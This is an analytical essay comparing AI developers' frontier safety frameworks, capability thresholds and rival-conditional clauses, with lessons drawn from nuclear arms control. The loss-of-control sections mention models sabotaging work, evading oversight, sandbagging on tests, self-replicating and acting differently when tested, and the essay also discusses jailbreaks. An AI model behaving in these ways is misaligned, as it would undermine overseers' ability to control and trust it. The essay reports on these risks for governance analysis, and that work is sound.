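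Seismologists made more concrete progress, toward verifying a ban on nuclear tests. The Reagan administration opposed a ban, partly on the ground that the Soviet Union could cheat. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismometers near both countries' test sites. By July American scientists were recording close to the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, which most officials in Washington would have thought impossible a year earlier. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests, and when it resumed them in 1987 the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the explosions. Even so, they had learned how well the local rock carried signals, and they had set a precedent. In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's sites. The scientists had been able to work together without agreeing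 on anyone's intentions because they only needed to agree on how to read a seismogram.

The Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability had an even narrower purpose. Many computers stored years as two digits, and both governments feared that when the date changed at midnight on 31 December 1999, a fault might blank out a warning screen or show an attack that was not happening. In September 1999, months after NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia had frozen military contacts, their defence ministers agreed that Russian officers would sit beside Americans at an air base in Colorado and watch the same missile warning data. During the changeover, the officers saw Russia fire short-range missiles into Chechnya and identified them immediately. The centre closed in January 2000. Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed later that year to open a permanent one in Moscow, but their governments never did. The temporary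 centre had a deadline and a set end date, and it dealt with a fault that threatened both countries equally.

In 2015 the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) published a glossary of more than 200 nuclear terms, with China leading the work. Disarmament campaigners thought it was little to show for several years of meetings, and it did not require any of the five to change a weapon or a plan. But a translator in a crisis needs an agreed word for "launch" more than a paragraph of principles. The history of the term "strategic stability" also suggests that two governments can get a long way into discussions before they notice that they mean different things by it.

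### Which conditions hold for AI

In *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), Matthijs Maas draws on Adler's work to argue that small communities of experts could also help bring about controls on military AI. Several of the conditions behind the nuclear agreements exist for AI. A handful of companies and two governments matter most, as two governments did then. Chinese and Western scientists know one another, and some of them have access to officials. Loss of control, like nuclear winter, would also harm the party that caused it. A channel through which the United States and China could report AI incidents to each other would resemble the Year 2000 centre, since each side could want it without trusting the other or agreeing on what AI will do.

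Nixon and Brezhnev controlled every missile they agreed to give up, but private companies build and own the most capable AI models. A promise by Washington or Beijing therefore has little effect until the government turns it into rules that those companies must follow. The companies can also show restraint without waiting for a treaty, which no missile designer could do. Interceptors earned no revenue, and giving them up saved the United States and the Soviet Union a great deal of money, but an AI developer has investors and customers and loses income when it holds back a model.

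Nuclear negotiators had something to count, because American satellites could find Soviet silos and, as Podvig notes, American intelligence knew the number of missiles well. It was much worse at judging what the missiles could do, and that uncertainty fed the alarm of the late 1970s. AI models matter for what they can do, which is closer to a missile's accuracy than to the number of silos. Governments can count chips and large data centres, but better algorithms get more from the same chips, and anyone who steals a model's files can copy them without building anything a satellite could see. Tests of dangerous abilities might give negotiators something to measure, if rivals agreed on the tests and believed each other's results.

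AI developers also have less time to reach an agreement. Eight years passed between the American scientists' 1964 proposal and the treaty, but the missiles it concerned stayed in service for many years. Developers now replace their leading models within months. If rivals spent eight years negotiating a limit on a particular test score, models would exceed it long before the rivals signed. Experts could prepare the definitions and procedures in advance, as the American strategists did, and wait until leaders wanted an agreement.

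A Soviet planner could want American interceptors banned while seeing nothing wrong with Soviet ones. Similarly, two AI labs might sign a limit that binds both, even if each blames the other's carelessness for the risk.

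## How AI companies turn threat models into thresholds

Many AI developers already publish limits on their own models in frontier safety frameworks, which rivals can compare. These policies set out which severe risks a developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of capability. To set this level, called a capability threshold, the developer chooses a risk domain, such as biological weapons, writes scenarios in which its model contributes to a disaster, and works out what the model would have to be able to do in them. It then designs tests to find out how close a model is to the threshold, chooses safeguards for models that reach it, and assigns someone to decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

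The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two thresholds. The first is the level of ability at which a model without extra safeguards could enable extreme harm. The second is the amount of risk a developer will accept once the safeguards are in place. Two companies could agree on the first threshold and still make opposite decisions about the same model because one tolerates more risk.

### From a biological scenario to a release

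Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers every step from threat model to threshold for the threat of a novice with a biological weapon. Analysts identify the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then look for the smallest set of abilities a model would need to contribute to them, which the company calls a critical capability level. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches this level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. In April 2026 the company added a lower level for attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm.

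Expected harm is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage. Suppose analysts estimate that, without AI, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a novice carries out an attack that kills 10,000 people. They also estimate that an unprotected model would raise this chance to 1 in 1,000. Expected deaths would then rise from 1 a year to 10. Google DeepMind gives no figure for how large an increase is enough to reach its threshold, so its analysts have to judge.

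Before the company first releases a new frontier model to the public, it runs "early warning evaluations" based on the scenarios. Testers give the model extra tools and computing time, since an attacker might do the same. They also set an alert threshold to warn them if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) suggests testing whether a model can help at each main stage, from the first idea to the release of the biological agent, and whether it can do biological research without human help. It recommends combining several kinds of evidence, because a single test is unlikely to be conclusive.

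When a new Gemini model sets off the alert, Google DeepMind's staff, with outside experts if needed, judge how close it is to the critical level. If they think the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, they may simply adjust the alert threshold. If they conclude that it has reached the critical level, the company applies two kinds of safeguard.

The first kind of safeguard protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because someone who stole them could remove its safety training. Google DeepMind recommends a standard somewhat above the second of RAND's five security levels, with measures such as background checks and round-the-clock monitoring for intruders. It doesn't recommend stronger security because the people the model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. The second kind limits what users can do. A company may train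 the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor conversations, verify users' identities, and fix jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals.

Staff then write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body decides whether to release the model. The body can consider how well the safeguards worked in tests, how many people will have access, and what other companies' models already offer. The company does not need this approval to keep developing the model or to use it internally. After release, new evidence of misuse can reopen the decision.

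Google DeepMind does not define "acceptable" with a number, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls the framework's governance section thin. A rival that knew every step in the process could therefore still be unable to predict the decision.

### Six frameworks compared

Other developers follow a similar process, but they don't all cover the same dangers. The table compares Google DeepMind's framework with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and three others. The entries for Meta and xAI come from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The last column covers the framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory published with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. A dash means that a framework has no separate threshold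 or category for a danger, though the developer may deal with it in another policy.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version and date | 3.4, July 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 | 2, April 2025 | As of December 2025 | As of December 2025 | 1.0, July 2025 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Help to people with basic technical training; replacing scarce specialists | Help to people with low to medium resources | Help to novices with known agents; help to experts with new ones | Help to groups at several levels of skill | Part of malicious use | Covered |
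| Cyberattack | – | Help with high-impact attacks | Two levels, the higher for attacks that need no human guidance | Covered | Part of malicious use | Covered |
| Automated AI research | Replacing all the company's researchers, or doubling the pace of progress | Speeding up progress substantially; replacing any research team | Equivalent to giving every researcher a skilled assistant | – | – | Covered |
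| Loss of control | Sabotage by a system with wide access and responsibility | Stealth and awareness of its situation | Under research, no threshold | – | Covered | Deception, self-replication and collusion between systems |
| Manipulation | – | Exploratory threshold | – | – | – | Covered |

Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its framework as current on 2 December. OpenAI's framework is the oldest of the three American ones with a known version. Before 2025, the company had said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, Fortune (2025) reported. Under version 2, it can release a model with High capability if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not yet specified those safeguards.

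In August 2026, after tests and expert assessments of its Astra model, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was by then already rewriting the framework because models were reaching levels that it had mostly imagined in 2023.

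Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no cyber threshold, so the same model would not have crossed one if Anthropic had trained it. The policy covers only the most severe harms, such as threats to human survival or to the stability of global systems, and Anthropic deals with other dangers elsewhere. Anthropic might well have restricted such a model anyway, but a rival could not learn from this policy when it would do so.

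### Why companies converged on the novice

Biological and chemical weapons are the only danger that all six frameworks include. In its paper on biosafety, the Frontier Model Forum found that its members' thresholds were mostly slight variations on one question: whether a model gives people with limited scientific expertise significantly more help than other resources in obtaining, producing or deploying a biological threat.

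The forum's reasons for this convergence are partly practical. A capability threshold is a compromise between limiting the computing power used to train a model and limiting the probability of an attack. Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor measure of what a model can do in biology. People care about the probability of an attack, but nobody can estimate it reliably.

A language model should also help novices the most, because a trained biologist already has much of the knowledge a novice lacks. Testing with novices is easier too, since developers can recruit ordinary volunteers. But a novice would still need a laboratory and dangerous materials, so the forum treats the threshold mainly as a reason to investigate further or add safeguards.

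The companies agree less about models that help experts. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can make a biological threat without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment. A model reaches Anthropic's second threshold if a well-funded team can cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse by using the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could design such a weapon. Until February 2026, the corresponding threshold concerned state weapons programmes with moderate resources. Anthropic revised the newer wording in May to fit the threat it had in mind more closely.

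### One threshold, two tests

Thresholds for how much a model helps novices can sound almost the same but require different tests. In the forum's comparison, OpenAI's High level applies when a model gives novices "meaningful" help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Amazon's threshold applies when a model gives non-experts "material uplift" that enables them to reliably produce and deploy a weapon, beyond what other publicly available research or tools offer.

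Suppose researchers give three groups of 100 novices a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a weapon. The first group has only the tools of 2021, and 5 people succeed. The second can use everything now available to the public, including other companies' AI models, and 15 succeed. The third can also use a new model, and 18 succeed.

OpenAI would compare 18 with 5 and probably conclude that the model gives meaningful help. It would then have to protect the model's weights and add safeguards against misuse before releasing it. Amazon would compare 18 with 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and could release the same model without extra safeguards. Amazon would also need evidence that novices could succeed reliably and deploy the weapon, while OpenAI's threshold covers only creating it. The control group in Active Site's laboratory trial, which had the internet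 of 2025 but no AI models, falls between the two baselines, so neither company could apply the result directly to its own threshold.

Comparing each new model with what is already available can miss a gradual rise in risk. If six companies in turn release models that each help 3 more novices in 100 succeed, the number who succeed rises from 15 to 33 in 100, though no single release adds much. The forum calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline prevents it but can hold back a careful company while others release similar models with weaker protection, and it doesn't reflect other changes in the threat.

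The forum also notes that companies describe the uplift that matters as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" without defining these words. An agreement between rivals to stop at "significant uplift to novices" could therefore leave both free to continue. Neither could use the threshold to predict what the other would do until they had specified the control group, the task and the size of the difference.

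### Automated research

Thresholds for AI research are even harder to compare, because each company measures against its own staff or its own history. Google DeepMind's higher level applies when AI can fully automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. Anthropic's threshold applies when AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or when the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automation.

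Anthropic uses "doubling" to mean making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, models gain the equivalent of a ninefold increase in scale. At double the pace, they would gain the equivalent of an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). This would take much more than doubling researchers' productivity, because researchers may run into other limits, such as a shortage of chips.

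In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. Anthropic would not consider it crossed if, for example, progress would have fallen to half its earlier pace without AI tools and the tools doubled it, restoring that pace. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it has the same effect as giving every researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model could do that even if overall progress did not speed up.

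The safeguards also differ. When a model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, the company must apply security controls. At the level where AI can replace a research team, Google DeepMind recommends RAND's fourth security level, but only if the whole field adopts it. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and search the logs for signs of misconduct by people or AI systems. It also plans to publish a risk report that at least one independent expert has reviewed.

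Anthropic has also found it hard to tell whether a model is below such a threshold. In February 2026, under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling out the threshold required more subjective judgments than it would like. It also published a report on the model's sabotage risk so that its case for safety did not rest on that judgment alone.

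### Loss of control and manipulation

Researchers can't assess loss of control by comparing people who have an AI model with people who don't, because the danger comes from the model itself. They have to find out what the model tends to do as well as what it can do, and it may behave differently if it recognises a test. The Frontier Model Forum describes these risks as entirely new, with no established methods of assessment.

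Companies set their thresholds in different ways. Google DeepMind looks at whether a model is so good at understanding its situation and evading basic oversight that the company can no longer rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Anthropic also considers how people use the model. Its threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets, so the same model could be below the threshold as a public chatbot and above it as a research assistant inside an AI company.

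Anthropic then has to argue that sabotage is unlikely. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) does so partly by claiming that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several of the remaining possibilities. A competitor might accept two of these claims and reject the third, which would be a more precise disagreement than one about whether loss of control is possible.

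According to The Decoder, OpenAI sets thresholds for a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI has kept autonomous replication and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) as research subjects because it does not yet have good enough ways to assess them. A severe risk can therefore have no threshold if nobody knows how to measure it.

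Manipulation fits these criteria badly for a different reason. A campaign to change people's beliefs may take months, and others can answer it while it is under way. OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion, but its second does not. Google DeepMind has a threshold for models that can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. It calls this threshold exploratory and recommends only moderate security because society has time to defend itself.

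Shanghai AI Laboratory takes manipulation more seriously than most American developers do. Its framework uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for risks it considers intolerable. In 2025, the lab applied these to recent models and placed most of them beyond the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, but none beyond the yellow line for cyberattacks. An American company could test the same models under its own framework and report nothing about manipulation.

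### From three frameworks to twelve

In August 2024 METR compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three companies had capability thresholds, promised security measures and safeguards on use, and set conditions for stopping development or release. By December 2025 METR had twelve frameworks to compare, including those of Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, the South Korean company Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

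All twelve policies describe safeguards for models in use, some form of accountability and a plan for updating the policy, and eleven describe how the company will protect model weights. The least common elements are mostly those that could require a company to stop, or show that it should. Nine policies have capability thresholds or conditions for halting a release, eight have conditions for halting development, and seven commit the company to bringing out a model's full abilities during tests. If tests don't do this, a dangerous model might seem to be below a threshold.

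According to METR's list, eleven of the twelve frameworks cover biological weapons, and nearly as many cover cyberattack. Only six explicitly cover automated AI research, and about five cover some form of misalignment, autonomy or loss of control. Only the frameworks of Google DeepMind and the chipmaker NVIDIA cover manipulation.

NVIDIA and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses, are the clearest outliers because neither sets the usual kind of capability thresholds. NVIDIA includes large-scale unlawful discrimination among its risks and judges risk partly by a model's purpose and autonomy. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory results and insecure code. These harms are serious, and a company that sells software to banks has good reasons to care about them, but most of them already happen without any advance in AI. A shared threshold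 based on whether a model could help novices make biological weapons would have little connection to the risks Cohere has chosen to manage.

The frameworks also differ in how precise they try to be. Magic, which builds AI for programming, and xAI rely heavily on test scores, while Microsoft prefers descriptions in words because methods of assessing risk are still changing. A score is easier for rivals to coordinate on, but it may be a poor measure of danger.

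Anthropic has moved away from fixed rules. Its 2023 policy named specific tests, but in 2024 it replaced them with a general requirement to argue that a model is far enough from a threshold. In 2026 it stopped listing the controls that future models will need, and now requires a strong argument that those models are safe. These changes let the company respond to dangers it did not foresee, but they also make the policy less useful for coordinating with other developers. Anthropic warns that developers may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment.

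### Agreement, copying or outside pressure

The best evidence that AI companies agree about a threat is that they keep it in their policies when they could drop it. OpenAI removed persuasion, and Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold, although an earlier version listed cyber operations as an area of concern. Both companies kept biological and chemical weapons through every rewrite. Google DeepMind did too, but changed its wording from significant help with laboratory protocols to additional expected harm. These companies have been willing to drop categories they no longer find useful, so they probably kept this one because they all believe the danger is real.

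Copying explains much of the common structure. Google DeepMind's framework cites documents by METR, the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic and OpenAI among its influences, and Anthropic said in 2024 that it wanted its policy to inspire others. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an account of the reasoning behind Anthropic's latest rewrite, lists building consensus and common knowledge about AI risks as one of the policy's original aims. Borrowed thresholds can still help rivals compare their models, but twelve companies using the same idea don't provide twelve independent judgments that it is right. Companies can copy a weaker policy just as easily. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, hopes that other companies will adopt Anthropic's new risk reports but worries that they will use Anthropic's changes as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

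Companies also wrote frameworks partly because of outside pressure. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments they would publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Most of the twelve frameworks came after that promise. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, and the European Union's code of practice calls for measurable levels of risk.

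In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in the older *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI said the older document was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. OpenAI may therefore have the same two categories as other companies more because of regulators than because of a shared threat model.

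## How the frameworks were received and what they say about rivals

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. The commitments contained no exception for what rivals might do. The UK government, which hosted the summit with South Korea, listed OpenAI, Google, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates and the Chinese developer Zhipu among the sixteen. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* reproduces the text, which set the next summit, in France in February 2025, as the deadline for publishing the frameworks.

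Ten of the sixteen original signatories published a framework by the deadline, if a draft from xAI counts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before making the promise, so only seven companies published their first framework between the promise and the deadline. In December 2025, METR's list of twelve frameworks still included none from six of the original signatories: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

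Nobody could penalise them for this. Ten out of sixteen is 63%, a little above the 50% confidence a lab needed in its rival before holding back in the two-lab example. But a lab gives up far less by writing a framework than by halting a model, so rivals could probably rely on the promise to stop less than the Seoul record suggests.

### Exceptions for careless rivals

The idea of an exception predates the Seoul promise. METR's 2023 proposal for such policies, which *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes, would have let a developer continue if rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had exhausted every other remedy, including lobbying for regulation. The developer would have had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

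Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a narrower exception. According to GovAI, Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version, from October 2024, required only that another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate.

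In April 2025, OpenAI added its own clause to its framework, allowing it to lower the safeguards it requires in one area, such as biology, if it rigorously confirms that a rival has developed or released a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable protection. OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the rival and share information to prove it. OpenAI reasoned that a careless rival raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve.

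OpenAI's public explanation, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, mentions only a rival that releases a dangerous system. The framework itself also covers a rival that develops one without releasing it, which would be much harder to confirm from outside. Fortune reported that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute was among the clause's critics. A less noticed passage of the framework may matter more. When OpenAI's safety advisers decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough, they routinely consider the risk that other companies' models already create. They can do this without using the clause, and so without announcing anything.

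Google DeepMind takes a similar approach with fewer conditions, since it does not promise to announce when a rival's conduct has affected a decision or to remain stricter than that rival. It reasons that if other public models are as capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. It can also accept its security as adequate if that security matches what other developers apply to similar models. The company calls AI safety a global public good and argues that some measures would protect society only if every relevant developer adopted them.

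Meta built the comparison with rivals into its threshold. In the version METR quotes, a model reaches Meta's critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the company's catastrophic scenarios. Once a competitor's model gives attackers the same help, Meta's model arguably no longer meets that test, so Meta could proceed without relaxing any rule.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped this language and moved a demanding security standard, RAND's fourth level, from the company's own requirements to its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promised to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals did.

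The current version requires Anthropic to delay a model because of catastrophic risk in two situations. Both involve a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay as needed until it can strongly argue that the risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon, can make that argument. Anthropic must then match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a cost similar to or lower than the competitor's, Anthropic will try to match it but may release models in the meantime.

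This leaves out the most dangerous kind of race, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic has said it may still pause in that situation, and would strongly consider it, but the policy does not require it to.

The policy attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told *Time* that unilateral promises made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In its announcement, Anthropic also said its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could not show that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic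 had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but found its evidence too weak to do so. It also considered some of the strongest safeguards impossible without government help.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a different emphasis in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that the main purpose was to correct design flaws, and that he does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky thinks the company could meet the security requirements in that time only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting its models so heavily that the effect would be the same. GovAI notes that these requirements also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

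Karnofsky's view bears on whether an agreement could revive the old promise. Better assurance about rivals could change Anthropic's mind if it held back only because it doubted them, but not if it thinks they will not slow down in any case or that the evidence cannot yet persuade them.

GovAI had always thought a pause was unlikely, and on balance it preferred an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep. But it also thought a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger, unlike a report that calls the risk too high and then justifies a release. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments and were asking why anyone else should make commitments if Anthropic could not keep its own.

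These observers disagreed partly about what the old promise had been. GovAI points out that the earlier exception was in a footnote, so every commitment was conditional in principle. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader quoted an earlier description of such commitments, which said a company would delay deployment or development if needed. The reader granted that this did not explicitly promise a unilateral pause, but thought it would be odd if it meant delaying only when others did too. When careful readers interpret a public promise so differently, rivals can learn little from it about what to expect.

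### When a conditional promise supports restraint

The two-lab example shows why a company might reasonably make its restraint conditional. With disaster probabilities of 0.25 and 0.30, a lab that holds back while its rival races gets −3, and one that races too gets −2. Suppose the lab promises to hold back unless it discovers that its rival is racing. If it finds out immediately, it gets −2, the same as if it had raced from the start. If it finds out late and gets −2.5, it needs to be only one-third confident, instead of one-half, that its rival will hold back for holding back to be worthwhile.

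The promise also changes what the rival can gain. In the example's prisoner's dilemma, a lab gets 8 by racing alone, 6 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If the other lab responds halfway through, the racer gets about 4.5, less than the 6 it would get if both held back. A quick and believable response can therefore sustain restraint even in a game where unconditional promises fail. This is the best argument for clauses about rivals. An unconditional promise may be less credible because everyone can see how much a lab could lose by keeping it.

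With more than two companies, however, a single defector may release all the others from their commitments. Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors applies only if all of them are careful. If it has five competitors and each independently has a 90% chance of being careful, the chance that all five are is 59%. Every company with a clause like OpenAI's could reduce its safeguards to slightly above those of the worst company. Each might honestly judge that its own reduction adds little risk, but together the reductions could add a lot.

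The level of safeguards a policy starts from also matters. GovAI observes that Anthropic's old policy started with strong safeguards and allowed the company to lower them if rivals were careless, while the new one starts lower and adds safeguards if rivals do or if Anthropic has a clear lead. Two labs with the old type of policy would both hold back until one saw the other race, but if each waited for proof of the other's restraint, they could race indefinitely even if both would prefer to stop.

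Under its current rules, OpenAI needs proof before it may relax its safeguards, so they stay in place if it cannot tell what a rival is doing. Anthropic's current rules, by contrast, impose a duty to delay only when it has proof, and the company admits that it will often lack enough information. A rival that wants Anthropic to hold back therefore has to reveal much more about its own safety work.

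A clause can support restraint only if rivals can predict when a company will use it and when it will stop. The table compares the current versions, and a dash means the policy has no such provision.

| | What a rival does | Evidence needed | Public notice | Return to the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Develops or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation before relaxing | Required | – |
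| Google DeepMind | Offers a similar model with few safeguards | The company's own assessment | – | – |
| Meta | Already offers attackers the same help | The company's own assessment | – | – |
| Anthropic | Lacks strong safeguards, or catches up | Strong or clear evidence before a duty to delay applies | Reasons for proceeding appear in risk reports | Duty applies whenever its conditions hold |

OpenAI's clause is the closest to what is needed in the two-lab example, but it does not require the company to restore its safeguards if the rival improves, so a temporary lapse by one company could lower standards permanently. A better clause might apply when an independent tester confirms that a rival has released a model that scores above a specified level and has no filters against biological misuse. The company could then relax its own matching filter after 30 days' public notice. It would have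 to restore the filter once the rival added one, or after six months unless the tester confirmed the problem again.

Outside confirmation matters because a false alarm can lower each lab's payoff from 6 to −2. Advance notice gives the rival time to correct a mistake or fix the problem, and it shows other companies that the change is a response to someone else's conduct. Limiting the change to one filter keeps a lab from using a rival's lapse in biology as an excuse to weaken its own cybersecurity safeguards.

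OpenAI has also shown that a company can slow down without waiting for its rivals. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and early signs that its Astra model might reach the Critical level, it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company reported great cost and delay to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

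This counts against the claim that no developer will give anything up alone. But OpenAI was responding to a failure in its own systems, and two weeks is far shorter than the years Karnofsky had in mind. The episode also exposed a gap in the framework. OpenAI had written there that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical capability, but it was still working on the update when Astra reached that level.

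### Grades from outside

Several organisations grade the companies, which could help rivals judge one another if the grades were reliable. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute collects evidence on dozens of indicators, covering areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and present harms, and asks a panel of independent experts to grade each company. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, with 2.67 and 2.31 points on a four-point scale. Google DeepMind received a C, with 2.08. The other five, xAI, Zhipu, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, scored between 0.98 and 1.17. No company received higher than a D for its plans to prevent existential danger from its own technology.

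SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how well companies manage risk, using standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Meta ranked above Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings but well below it in the Index. The Index covers much of a company's conduct, while SaferAI concentrates on procedures for managing risk. A company deciding which rivals to trust would therefore get a different answer depending on which it consulted.

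Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices already found across the twelve would score 52%, so companies could improve considerably by copying one another. The elements most often missing included numerical limits on acceptable risk and capability thresholds for pausing development, which a rival would most need to know. The paper comes from researchers at SaferAI, so its low scores are not independent support for SaferAI's ratings.

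All of these scores predate Anthropic's rewrite. They are also based mostly on what companies have written down and disclosed, so a high score does not show that a company would keep an expensive promise.

### From voluntary promises to law

Lawmakers have since made some of the common structure mandatory. California's Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. The framework must explain how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and other serious crimes that an AI system commits without meaningful human oversight, and systems that evade their developer's control.

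New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, also requires published frameworks, and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. In Europe, developers can show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act by following the Code of Practice. Its signatories must set measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. They must also consider weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Lawmakers therefore addressed the dangers that most companies already covered, and in Europe they added manipulation, which most companies had left out. Neither the code nor the California law treats automated AI research as a separate category.

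These laws matter most for companies that had promised nothing or had not kept their promise. Mistral, which had no framework on METR's list, signed the European code. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act still applies to it, so it has to show compliance in another way. A company that made no commitment at Seoul, such as DeepSeek, has duties under the same act if it puts a sufficiently powerful model on the European market.

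The European code may also change whose conduct sets the standard. Its signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which METR (2025), in a template for writing one, interprets as a duty to meet and exceed best practice. If regulators enforce that interpretation, the most careful company's practices will raise what regulators expect of the others. Under the companies' own clauses, by contrast, the least careful rival determines how far everyone may relax.

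California lets each developer choose its own thresholds, and a company that must comply with whatever it publishes has a reason to publish less. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for regulators. OpenAI says its voluntary framework may define catastrophic risk differently and go beyond what the law requires. The clauses about rivals are in the voluntary documents, and a court may have little power to review when a company uses them.

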